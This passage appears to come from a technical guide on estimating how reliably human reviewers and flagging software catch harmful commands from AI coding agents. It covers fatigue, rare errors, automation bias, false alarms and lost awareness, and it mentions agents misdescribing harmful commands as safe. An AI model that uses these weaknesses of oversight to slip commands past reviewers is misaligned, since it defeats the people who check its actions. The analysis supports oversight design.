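That change in criterion raises the miss probability from 10% to 30% and cuts false calls from about 17 per shift to fewer than 3. A reviewer who kept the old criterion would reject about 17 sound requests per shift to catch one harmful request every few weeks, so the change isn't a sign of laziness.

The improvement is still worth having, since harm would rise only if the miss probability grew more than tenfold. But an analyst who applied the old credit of 10 to the new version would predict one harmful approval a year when the true figure was three. This mistake matters most for good reviewers, because reviewers who already miss 86% can't get much worse. Even if they missed everything after the improvement, harm would fall by a factor of 8.6.

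### Entering both effects in the analysis

For long sessions, the analyst should replace the single catch rate with one that depends on how long the reviewer has been working, and then average it over the shift:

average catch rate = sum of (share of harmful requests in each period × catch rate in that period)

The reviewer's catch rate in each part of the session is weighted by the share of harmful requests that arrive in that part, because harmful requests may cluster. If programmers start their riskiest jobs at the end of the day, the reviewer's catch rate at that time counts for more.

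Suppose the catch rate starts at 17% and falls towards 5%, with the remaining gap halving every 15 minutes. If harmful requests arrive evenly, the average catch rate is about 11.5% over a half-hour session and 5.7% over six hours, which is close to the earlier estimate of 6.5%. The exact shape of the curve hardly matters in a long shift, so the company should put most of its effort into measuring the catch rate late in the shift. It should restart the curve after a break only if its own measurements show that reviewers recover.

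To account for rare errors, the analyst should use a catch rate measured at close to the real prevalence. A test in which half of the requests are harmful is quick and cheap, but it can greatly overstate the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 misses 10% of harmful requests in such a test. If only 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, an ideal reviewer with the same sensitivity, who weighed misses against false alarms in the same way, would miss 85%. The people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment shifted their criterion by about three-quarters of the ideal amount, and a reviewer who did the same would miss about 67%. The analyst would calculate a credit of 10 from the test, when the real one would be 1.5 or less. Planting errors in the queue also raises the prevalence, so the catch rate may fall again if the company stops planting them.

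To adjust for both long sessions and rare errors, it is safer to add the criterion shifts than to multiply probabilities. A fall in catches from 17% to 5% over a session corresponds to a criterion shift of 0.69 standard deviations. Adding that shift for the reviewer whose miss probability rose from 10% to 30% as errors became rarer would give a miss probability of 57% late in a session. Scaling the miss probability in proportion would give about 35%, and scaling the catch rate would give 79%. Adding the shifts assumes that long sessions change only the criterion. It may also underestimate the miss probability, because Baddeley and Colquhoun found in 1969 that the criterion rose more over a session when signals were rarer.

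The worked case needs only the adjustment for session length, because dangerous commands were also rare in Anthropic's experiment and the early catch rate of 17% already includes much of the effect of rarity. Adjusting for a six-hour shift lowers the average catch rate to about 6%. The reviewer would miss about 94 of the year's 100 harmful requests, which gives a credit of 1.06.

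## Accounting for automation bias

Each request in the worked case comes with the agent's reason for the command. If the reason sounds sensible, the reviewer may approve the command without reading it closely. This automation bias can make even a rested reviewer with plenty of time miss harmful requests. To account for it, an analyst has to estimate how much the machine's advice changes the miss probability and check that the starting catch rate doesn't already include the effect.

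### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation, where pilots rely on autopilots and automated warnings. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues, who divided the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the automation didn't detect it. In a commission error, they wrongly follow an automated aid's advice.

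*Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who explain both by arguing that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they have.

Suppose the company in the worked case adds a scanner that marks dangerous commands. If the scanner fails to mark a command that deletes a database, and the reviewer approves the command because it is unmarked, the reviewer has made an omission error. If the agent claims that the command only clears temporary files, and the reviewer believes the claim and approves it, the reviewer has made a commission error. Both errors are misses. If the scanner marks a safe command and the reviewer rejects it because of the mark, that is also a commission error, but it is a false call, so it doesn't belong in the miss probability.

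### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 research review traced automation bias to the way attention works rather than to mere carelessness, as Siddique (2026) notes in *The Competence Shadow*. Siddique applies the idea to engineers reviewing an AI-written list of hazards, who can check the listed hazards or look for missing ones. Checking the list has a clear end and shows visible progress, while a search for missing hazards could go on indefinitely, so most of their effort goes to the list. Siddique estimates the share at 60 to 70% but did not measure it.

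Eye movements provide some direct evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of radiologists using AI prompts to look for breast cancer. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists looked at it less often and for less time, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%.

Inattention doesn't explain every case of automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. A company therefore can't assume reviewers have checked a command just because the logs show they opened the relevant file.

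Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, summarises Parasuraman and Manzey as finding that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training alone doesn't prevent the errors. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a company's reviewers are free of the bias because they are senior engineers.

### What the experiments found

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested radiologists with different amounts of experience. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes the design, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

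Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These error rates can't be used as probabilities of missing a cancer, because a radiologist can choose the wrong BI-RADS category without overlooking a tumour.

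Lyell and colleagues' own experiment is more useful to a risk analyst because it includes a condition with no advice. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients each. Each patient's list included one medicine that was unsafe for them. The prescribing software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the unsafe medicine for another three, and missed it but flagged a safe one for the remaining three.

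The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a drug reference available in the software. Without alerts, the students missed 49.1% of the unsafe medicines. They missed 8.3% when the software flagged the right medicine and 77.8% when it flagged the wrong one. If they were reviewers, their oversight credit would fall from 2.0 with no alerts to 1.3 with wrong alerts.

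The students also left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of the cases where the software wrongly flagged it, compared with 7.4% of cases without alerts. Such mistakes would be false calls in an approval queue, and in a hospital they could do as much damage as a miss if the patient needed the medicine.

Lyell and colleagues thought harder tasks might make the students more dependent on the alerts, so they gave some scenarios longer patient histories and more medicines, and interrupted the students during others. Neither change had a significant effect on automation bias. This evidence gives an analyst little reason to use a larger automation bias factor for a busy reviewer.

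Several other studies show the same tendency but don't provide enough data for a multiplier:

- Clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, according to *Black Box Warning*. That would be a credit of 4, but an analyst would also need to know how often clinicians misread the same recordings without the computer.
- Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which family doctors chose a drug, saw wrong advice and in some cases abandoned a correct answer.
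- A randomised trial found automation bias in physicians who used a language model, even when the model was wrong, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports.
- In a field experiment with 758 consultants that Siddique cites, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

The consultants' result shows why an analyst needs both error rates, not just the difference between them. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 71% nearly triples the error rate, while a fall from 60% to 41% raises it by only about half.

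### Turning a result into a performance-shaping factor

The simplest factor for automation bias is the error rate when the AI's suggestion is wrong divided by the error rate when it is right. Very experienced radiologists made errors on 54.5% of mammograms with wrong suggestions and 17.7% with right ones, which gives a factor of 3.1. Multiplying by this factor can produce a probability above 1, as can happen with HEART's multipliers.

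Multiplying the odds avoids this problem. The odds of a miss are the probability of a miss divided by the probability of a catch, so a miss probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4, or four misses for every catch. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. If p₀ is the error probability in the comparison condition and p₁ is the error probability with wrong advice, the odds multiplier is:

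M = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

For the very experienced radiologists:

M = (0.545 / 0.455) / (0.177 / 0.823) ≈ 5.6

To apply the multiplier M to a starting miss probability N, the analyst can use the SPAR-H correction formula from the discussion of starting values, which gives N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1). Dividing this probability by one minus itself gives the new odds of a miss, M × N / (1 − N), so the formula multiplies the old odds by M. With a multiplier of 5.6, a miss probability of 0.01 becomes 0.054, close to the 0.056 that simple multiplication gives. A probability of 0.86 becomes 0.97, whereas simple multiplication would give an impossible 4.8.

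Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to use the formula when simple multiplication would give a probability above 1. With an odds multiplier, the analyst should use the formula every time, because switching between the two methods can make a worse reviewer appear much better. Simple multiplication by 5.6 turns a starting miss probability of 0.17 into 0.95. A starting probability of 0.18 would become 1.01, so the analyst would switch to the formula and get 0.55.

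The two experiments with enough data give these multipliers:

| People and task | Comparison condition | Errors in comparison | Errors with wrong advice | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, rating mammograms | Right advice | 20.3% | 80.2% | 16 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Right advice | 18.7% | 75.2% | 13 |
| Very experienced radiologists | Right advice | 17.7% | 54.5% | 5.6 |
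| Medical students, missing an unsafe medicine | Right advice | 8.3% | 77.8% | 39 |
| Medical students, missing an unsafe medicine | No advice | 49.1% | 77.8% | 3.6 |

### Comparing wrong advice with no advice

The radiologists' multipliers are seriously flawed because the study did not compare the radiologists' results with their performance without AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Right suggestions presumably help people, so the gap between performance with right and wrong suggestions includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. An analyst who starts from a catch rate without advice needs a multiplier that measures only the harm.

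Wrong advice multiplied the students' odds of a miss by 39 compared with right advice, but by only 3.6 compared with no advice. For a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful requests without advice, a multiplier of 39 would give a miss probability of 81% and a credit of 1.2, while a multiplier of 3.6 would give 29% and a credit of 3.5.

If the harm of bad advice made up the same share of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, for very experienced radiologists, their multiplier would fall from 5.6 to about 1.8. This is only a guess, since radiologists may benefit less than students from good advice, but it suggests that 3.6 may be too high for experienced reviewers.

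The multiplier of 3.6 is itself uncertain. If each prescribing scenario were an independent trial, the 95% range would be roughly 2.6 to 5.1. The true uncertainty is different because each student contributed several scenarios, and it is much larger when the result is applied to software engineers reading commands. Using a constant multiplier is also an assumption. Treating the students' result as a shift in criterion, as in the signal detection model, would raise a 10% miss probability to 31%, compared with 29% using the multiplier, so the choice between these two methods matters much less than the choice of comparison.

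### Whether relying on the machine is a mistake

People who rely on a mostly accurate system may be behaving sensibly. They can't check everything, and they may do better overall by accepting some of the system's mistakes than by working alone. On this view, an analyst who adds a penalty for automation bias treats a reasonable policy as a defect.

The prescribing experiment gives this argument some support. If the software flagged a share s of unsafe medicines and missed the rest, the students' results imply an overall miss rate of:

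8.3% × s + 77.8% × (1 − s)

That is lower than the 49.1% they missed on their own whenever s is above about 41%. With software that flagged 95% of the unsafe medicines, they would miss about 12%. The calculation assumes that students would trust better software no more than they trusted this software. That is doubtful, but they would probably still be better off with the better software.

Alerts have to flag a larger share of harmful requests to help a better reviewer. Suppose a reviewer misses only 10% of harmful requests without help, and right and wrong alerts change the odds of catching one as much as they did for the students. Alerts would then have to flag about 68% of harmful requests before they improved the overall catch rate.

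The argument is much weaker when the advice comes from the system under review. A coding agent that explains its own commands may be right about 999 requests out of 1,000, but the harm equation covers only the harmful one, and the agent's advice is wrong there if it presents that request as safe. If it presents every command as safe, its assurances don't help anyone tell a harmful command from a sound one, so an ideal reviewer would ignore them. A separate scanner is different because it can be right about some of the harmful requests.

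Reviewers may also trust an agent because harmful requests are rare, but the adjustment for prevalence already covers that. Rarity can't explain the results of the prescribing experiment, since every patient's list contained exactly one unsafe medicine whether the alerts were right, wrong or absent. Wrong advice did additional harm, which a risk model should include.

### When a separate factor counts the same thing twice

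Whaley and colleagues repeatedly warn analysts against counting one problem under several performance-shaping factors. In their example, time is short only because the action is complex and takes longer than usual, but an analyst might count both complexity and lack of time against it. They recommend choosing the main cause, and including both factors only if each would affect performance independently.

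Automation bias overlaps with several adjustments that an analyst may already have made. The most important overlap is with the starting catch rate. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were approving commands from a coding agent, so their 13.6% catch rate already reflects whatever trust they placed in the agent. Adding a factor of 3.6 for automation bias would count that trust twice. In the worked case, this would raise the miss probability from 94% to 98% and lower the credit from 1.06 to 1.02, a small change because the reviewer catches so little to begin with. For a company that had measured a 10% miss probability with the agent's explanations on the screen, the same double counting would cut the credit from 10 to 3.5.

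A dependence adjustment can also account for automation bias. The earlier SPAR-H estimate of 0.51 already includes the bias, because it assumed high dependence based on the reviewer's reliance on the agent's explanation. Multiplying the odds by 3.6 would count the bias twice, raising the miss probability to 0.79 and cutting the credit from 2 to 1.3.

SPAR-H has no factor called automation bias, but its factor for equipment and displays has a "Missing/Misleading" level for instruments that give inaccurate information. An analyst might choose that level because the agent sometimes misdescribes its commands. That choice already raises the reviewer's estimated error probability to account for bad advice, so the analyst should not raise it again because the reviewer believes the advice. SPAR-H's factor for fitness for duty covers overconfidence, so a reviewer's excessive trust in the agent could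 also be counted there.

A separate factor for automation bias makes sense when the starting value comes from people who had no automated advice but the job will give them some. For example, a company might test its reviewers on unlabeled commands and find that they miss 10% of the harmful ones. It then adds a second model that labels every command "safe" or "suspicious". For harmful commands that the model wrongly labels safe, the analyst could multiply the odds of a miss by 3.6, which raises the miss probability to 29%. For harmful commands that it correctly labels suspicious, the miss probability should fall, so applying the factor to every command would overestimate misses.

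The company could replace the borrowed multiplier with its own by giving the same harmful requests to two similar groups of reviewers and showing the labels to only one group. If reviewers missed 40% of the wrongly labelled requests when they couldn't see the labels and 60% when they could, the odds multiplier would be 2.25. For this job, the company could use the 60% directly. It would need the multiplier only to estimate how similar labels would affect another team whose catch rate it had measured without them.

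The worked case needs no separate factor for automation bias. Its catch rate stays at about 6% and its credit at 1.06, unless the company adds advice that the testers did not have.

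## Accounting for false alarms when software chooses what people review

The reviewer in the worked case looks at every request. The company could instead have software scan all 400 requests in a shift, show the reviewer only the few it flags as potentially dangerous, and let the rest run. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, call this the alerted-monitor role and give automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms as examples.

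To stop a harmful request, the software must flag it and the reviewer must then reject it. If people also look at some unflagged requests, they may catch a few more:

joint catch rate = d × a + (1 − d) × u

Here d is the software's detection rate, the share of harmful requests it flags. Of the harmful requests it flags, a is the share that the reviewer acts on correctly, and u is the share of unflagged harmful requests that people catch. If nobody looks at unflagged requests, u is 0.

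Suppose the software flags 90% of harmful requests and the reviewer rejects 60% of those. Together they catch 54 of the year's 100 harmful requests, which gives a credit of 2.2. Perfect software would raise the credit only to 2.5, while a perfect reviewer would raise it to 10.

If the software automatically blocked every request it flagged, it would stop 90 harmful ones. Adding a reviewer lets 36 of those through, but the reviewer can also release sound requests that the software flagged by mistake. The case for having a reviewer therefore depends on how many sound requests the software flags.

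### Why most flags are false

Suppose the software also flags 1% of sound requests. Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are real, where p is the share of all requests that are harmful and f is the share of sound requests that the software flags:

share of flags that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With 1 harmful request in 1,000, the share of flagged requests that are harmful is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. Over a year, the reviewer gets 90 real flags and 999 false ones. Most flags are false because sound requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, even though the software wrongly flags only 1 sound request in 100.

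Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have this problem. If the software flagged all 100 harmful requests, the share of flags that were real would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. If the coding agent improved until only 1 request in 10,000 was harmful, fewer than 1% of the same software's flags would be real.

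Some air traffic control systems perform about as badly. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings and 62% of conflict alerts (warnings that two aircraft are on conflicting paths) given to US controllers of en route traffic were nuisance alerts. Experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024).

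Flagging can make the reviewer's job easier even when most flags are false, because 1 in 12 flagged requests is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all requests. In the signal detection model, an ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 who would miss 85% of harmful requests when 1 in 1,000 is harmful would miss about 32% when 1 in 12 is. The real benefit is probably smaller, because harmless requests that software flags often look dangerous to people too, which makes them harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

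The reviewer would also have more than 80 minutes for each flag, since only about four arrive per shift. Few companies would pay someone to work at that pace. If the company gave the same person the flags from 92 times as many requests, the reviewer would again have 54 seconds for each flag.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who keep getting false alarms may start to respond to alarms slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) reports experiments on it.

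*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so they answered roughly half of the alarms when half were real. The other students answered either all of the alarms or none. If the reviewer responded to flags in this way and couldn't tell real ones from false ones, they would act on only 8% of the real flags. The software and the reviewer together would then catch about 7 of the year's 100 harmful requests.

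*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range. In its first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. In every condition, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how common faults were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real.

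The students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half of the experiment, they answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and almost all of them when 70% or more were real. Individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and 3 answered practically all.

Ignoring most alarms was a good way to earn money in this experiment. Students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so when only 10% of alarms were real, they did best by ignoring them all. A company, however, has much more to lose from a deleted database than from a delayed command. With 11 false flags for every real one, rejecting every flagged request would be the better policy if approving a harmful request did more than 11 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. A reviewer who can't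 check flags therefore adds little, and the company might do better to let the software block flagged requests.

The reviewer in the worked case can usually check an alarm by reading the command and the programmer's instruction. When Manzey and colleagues let people check alarms against other data in a second experiment, the cry-wolf effect shrank a lot. Making the checks more laborious did not bring it back, but giving people another task at the same time affected how they responded. An analyst should therefore worry more about false alarms if the reviewer is very busy or if the flagged command runs a script the reviewer can't open.

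Even a good detector may not help people as much as it should. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants got advice from an automated aid with a sensitivity of 3, along with an estimate of its certainty. They used the aid too little, so they performed poorly and much less efficiently than pairs of people working together.

The 60% response rate is therefore only an assumption, and the experiments already covered suggest a wide range. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier would have blocked, but they saw no flags. In the prescribing experiment, medical students, who could look up any medicine, avoided 91.7% of the unsafe ones that the software correctly flagged. With 90% detection, those response rates would give credits of about 1.2 and 5.7.

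### Evidence from air traffic control and tornado warnings

Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 conflict alerts, of which 45% were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false ones, but the study found no evidence that they ignored real alerts or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. An earlier analysis of 497 alerts from five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that aircraft came too close to each other no more often where false alerts were more common.

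These results give limited reassurance about the coding-agent reviewer. Controllers watch the traffic continuously, so they can judge an alert at once and often don't need it. The reviewer knows nothing about a request until the scanner flags it. More than half of the controllers' alerts were real, compared with 8% of the reviewer's flags.

An analyst also shouldn't use the overall response rate as the value of *a*. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. A controller who ignores false alerts is doing the job well, so the joint catch rate should include only the response rate for real alerts.

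Members of the public, who usually can't check a warning so easily, may react more like the students. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, with other conditions held constant. The study wasn't an experiment, so something else about those areas could explain part of the difference. People deciding whether to shelter also face different choices from a paid reviewer, and the percentages can't be used to adjust a miss probability.

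### Answering flags and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, doing nothing while it stays silent. According to a theory that Manzey and colleagues attribute to Meyer, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed events mainly reduce reliance. Some experiments support the theory, but in others false alarms reduced both.

The two affect the catch rate very differently. When false flags make reviewers less willing to act on flags, a falls and more harmful requests get through. Missed errors can make reviewers distrust the absence of a flag and start checking unflagged requests, which takes time but raises u. Reviewers who trust the absence of a flag too much make the omission errors that automation bias produces.

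People usually find it easy to trust the absence of a flag when errors are rare. In the worked case, the software leaves 98,911 requests unflagged in a year, and only 10 of them are harmful. The students in the chemical plant experiment trusted the absence of a flag even when it was much less reliable. In one condition, about one in seven unflagged containers was faulty, but every student still let nearly all the unflagged containers pass.

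If the reviewer checked all the unflagged requests and caught 6% of the harmful ones, the rate estimated for a full shift, they would catch fewer than one more harmful request a year. If the software flagged only half of the harmful requests, the same checks would catch three more a year. In both cases, the company would gain more by getting its reviewer to act on more of the real flags.

Alerting systems often produce more false alarms than misses because designers consider misses worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* gives this design choice some support. Pilots complied less with alerts as false ones became more common, but a system with four false alarms for every miss still improved their accuracy and their performance on another task. The scanner in the worked case produces about 100 false flags for every miss, so we can infer little about it from that result.

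### A simulation that assumes how reviewers respond

When errors are common, a much larger share of flags can be real. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states where 6% or more of the money paid is in error must cover part of the cost of benefits. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a system where a language model flags possible errors and a person checks them before the state pays.

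In the simulation, Chohlas-Wood took payment errors that auditors had recorded and, instead of running a language model, assumed that one would flag 80% of the errors visible in the case file. The other main assumptions were that 80% of flags would point to real errors and that reviewers would correct 80% of those errors. Together, the model and reviewers would catch and correct 64% of visible errors (80% × 80%), which gives a credit of 2.8. The credit would be lower for all errors, because income from a job that the applicant never mentioned usually leaves no trace in the file.

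Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, checking flags alone brought 19 below it. Adding a statistical risk score and ordinary checks of unflagged cases raised that number to 26. Using risk scores without flags brought 25 below the threshold, but reviewing cost about seven times as much in the median jurisdiction.

Nobody has measured whether reviewers would correct 80% of flagged errors. When Chohlas-Wood lowered that rate to 60%, flags alone worked in 17 jurisdictions and the combined approach in 24. Lowering the model's detection rate to 60% instead has the same effect on d × a, but the combined approach still worked in 25. Reviewers in the simulation can later search unflagged cases, which raises u, but they don't search flagged cases a second time.

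The assumption about reviewers also explains much of the combined approach's cost advantage. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer corrects 80% of flagged errors but has a 50% chance of fixing the errors in a part of the file they check without a flag. When both figures were set to 80%, reviewing without flags cost 2.8 times as much as the combined approach, instead of seven times.

None of the simulations changed the share of flags that were real. At the assumed five minutes per flag, reviewers spend about six minutes for each real error the model flags. If only 8% of flags were real, they would spend an hour per real error, and the cry-wolf experiments suggest that busy reviewers would also correct fewer of the errors. For 80% of flags to be real in the coding-agent case without lowering detection, the software could flag only about 1 in 4,400 sound requests. Chohlas-Wood recommends pilot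 studies that measure how accurately and quickly reviewers resolve flags in their normal work.

### Setting the flagging threshold

A company can usually choose how suspicious a request must look before the software flags it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also adds false flags, which may make reviewers less likely to act on the real ones. The best threshold therefore depends on how much false flags change reviewers' behavior.

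In the signal detection model, software that flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of sound ones has a sensitivity of about 3.6. The table shows what would happen at other thresholds under three assumptions about the reviewer. A steady reviewer always acts on 60% of real flags. A wary reviewer acts on 30% of real flags when almost no flags are real, rising linearly to 90% when all are. A matching reviewer acts on real flags at a rate equal to the percentage of flags that are real, as most of the students did in Bliss and colleagues' experiment.

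| Sound requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged per year | Share of flags that are real | Caught by steady reviewer | Caught by wary reviewer | Caught by matching reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 1% | 59 | 30 | 1 |
| 1% | 90 | 8% | 54 | 31 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 41% | 42 | 38 | 29 |
| 0.01% | 46 | 82% | 27 | 36 | 37 |

The company should choose the loosest threshold in the table for the steady reviewer and the strictest for the matching reviewer, even though the software flags fewer than half of the harmful requests at the strictest threshold. An engineer who tuned the software only on its detection rate would pick 10% in every case, and with a matching reviewer almost every harmful request would get through.

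When nobody checks unflagged requests, loosening the threshold helps only if detection rises by a larger factor than reviewers' response rate to real flags falls. Loosening it from 0.1% to 1% raises detection from 70% to 90%. If reviewers acted on 77% of real flags at the stricter setting, they would have to act on at least 60% at the looser one for the company to catch as many problems.

A company can find out how its reviewers react by running the software at two or three thresholds and measuring how many real flags they act on at each. The company should give them time to adjust, because the students' responses in the chemical plant experiment became more extreme with practice. At the 1% setting, a real flag appears about once every three shifts, so the company would have to plant harmful requests to measure the reviewers' response within a few weeks.

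## Accounting for lost awareness and fading skill

A catch rate a company measures at launch can be wrong a year later, even if the queue and the software stay the same. People who only monitor a system can lose track of its actions within minutes, and over months they can also forget how to do the work they are checking. Lost awareness is mostly a problem for people who have to step in suddenly, while fading skill can affect any reviewer whose judgement depends on knowledge they no longer use.

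### Losing track of what the system is doing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" as the combined loss of situation awareness (knowledge of what is going on in the system) and manual skill. Both losses can cause trouble when automation breaks down and a person has to take over.

Lost awareness takes time to rebuild. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains that people who run an industrial process by hand remember their earlier predictions and decisions about it rather than raw readings, and that these help them make the next ones. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once can use only minimal information.

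An engineer called to stop a coding agent has the same problem. The log may list every command run in the past hour, but the engineer still has to work out which data the agent has copied and whether the next deletion is part of the plan.

This delay belongs in the time calculation. In the earlier example, an engineer had five minutes to decide whether to stop an agent from overwriting the last good backup. With a median decision time of two minutes and a σ of 0.7, the chance of no decision in time was about 10%. If the engineer hasn't been following the agent and the median rises to four minutes, the chance becomes:

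P(no response) = 1 − Φ[ln(5 / 4) / 0.7] = 1 − Φ(0.32) ≈ 0.37

Experiments support the link between awareness and recovery. When an expert system that helped with a navigation task failed, people with less awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) similarly found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task.

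*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, discusses an earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies by some of the same researchers. DOA, or degree of automation, is how much of the work the machine does. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as it worked, but people had less awareness and performed worse when it failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The effect was much stronger when the automation went beyond analysing information and chose the action, as a coding agent does.

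Few of those studies tested real operators in complex jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. With more automation, the crews' awareness rose, and their handling of failures did not show the expected decline.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation never failed in that experiment. It guided crews through test procedures and kept working while a valve in the plant failed. The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were at the time. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did fit the lumberjack effect.

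The objection about what failed matters most for AI review, because an oversight credit concerns cases where the AI system itself makes the error. The nuclear experiment therefore offers little reassurance about a reviewer facing a mistaken agent, though it does suggest that reliable tools, such as an accurate summary of the agent's progress, could raise the reviewer's awareness. Neither side provides a multiplier for the miss probability.

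### How quickly drivers take back control

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond. The mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

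The longest takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Takeover times depend on how fast people want to respond as well as how fast they can. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded sooner in urgent situations, and when the request came with a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They responded more slowly when using a handheld device or looking at something else. Drivers who had already done one takeover in the experiment were also faster, which suggests that even a little practice helps.

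An average is a poor guide to the slowest people, who are the most likely to crash. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, about 1 in 20 would need more than seven seconds, nearly twice the average. An earlier review of eleven studies concluded that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

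Simulators may also give a poor estimate of takeover times on the road. Across 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the 129 studies, nearly all of which used simulators.

None of these times can serve as the median for an engineer stopping an agent. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, though the driver may still do the wrong thing. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the analysis of 129 studies, which they helped write, did not examine the quality of takeovers. A driver can also learn a lot from a one-second look at the road, whereas an engineer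 may have to read pages of commands.

More warning time doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when they have far too much. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. If a company sets its agent alarms to sound long before any danger, its engineers could therefore have more time for each decision but be less willing to respond.

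### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

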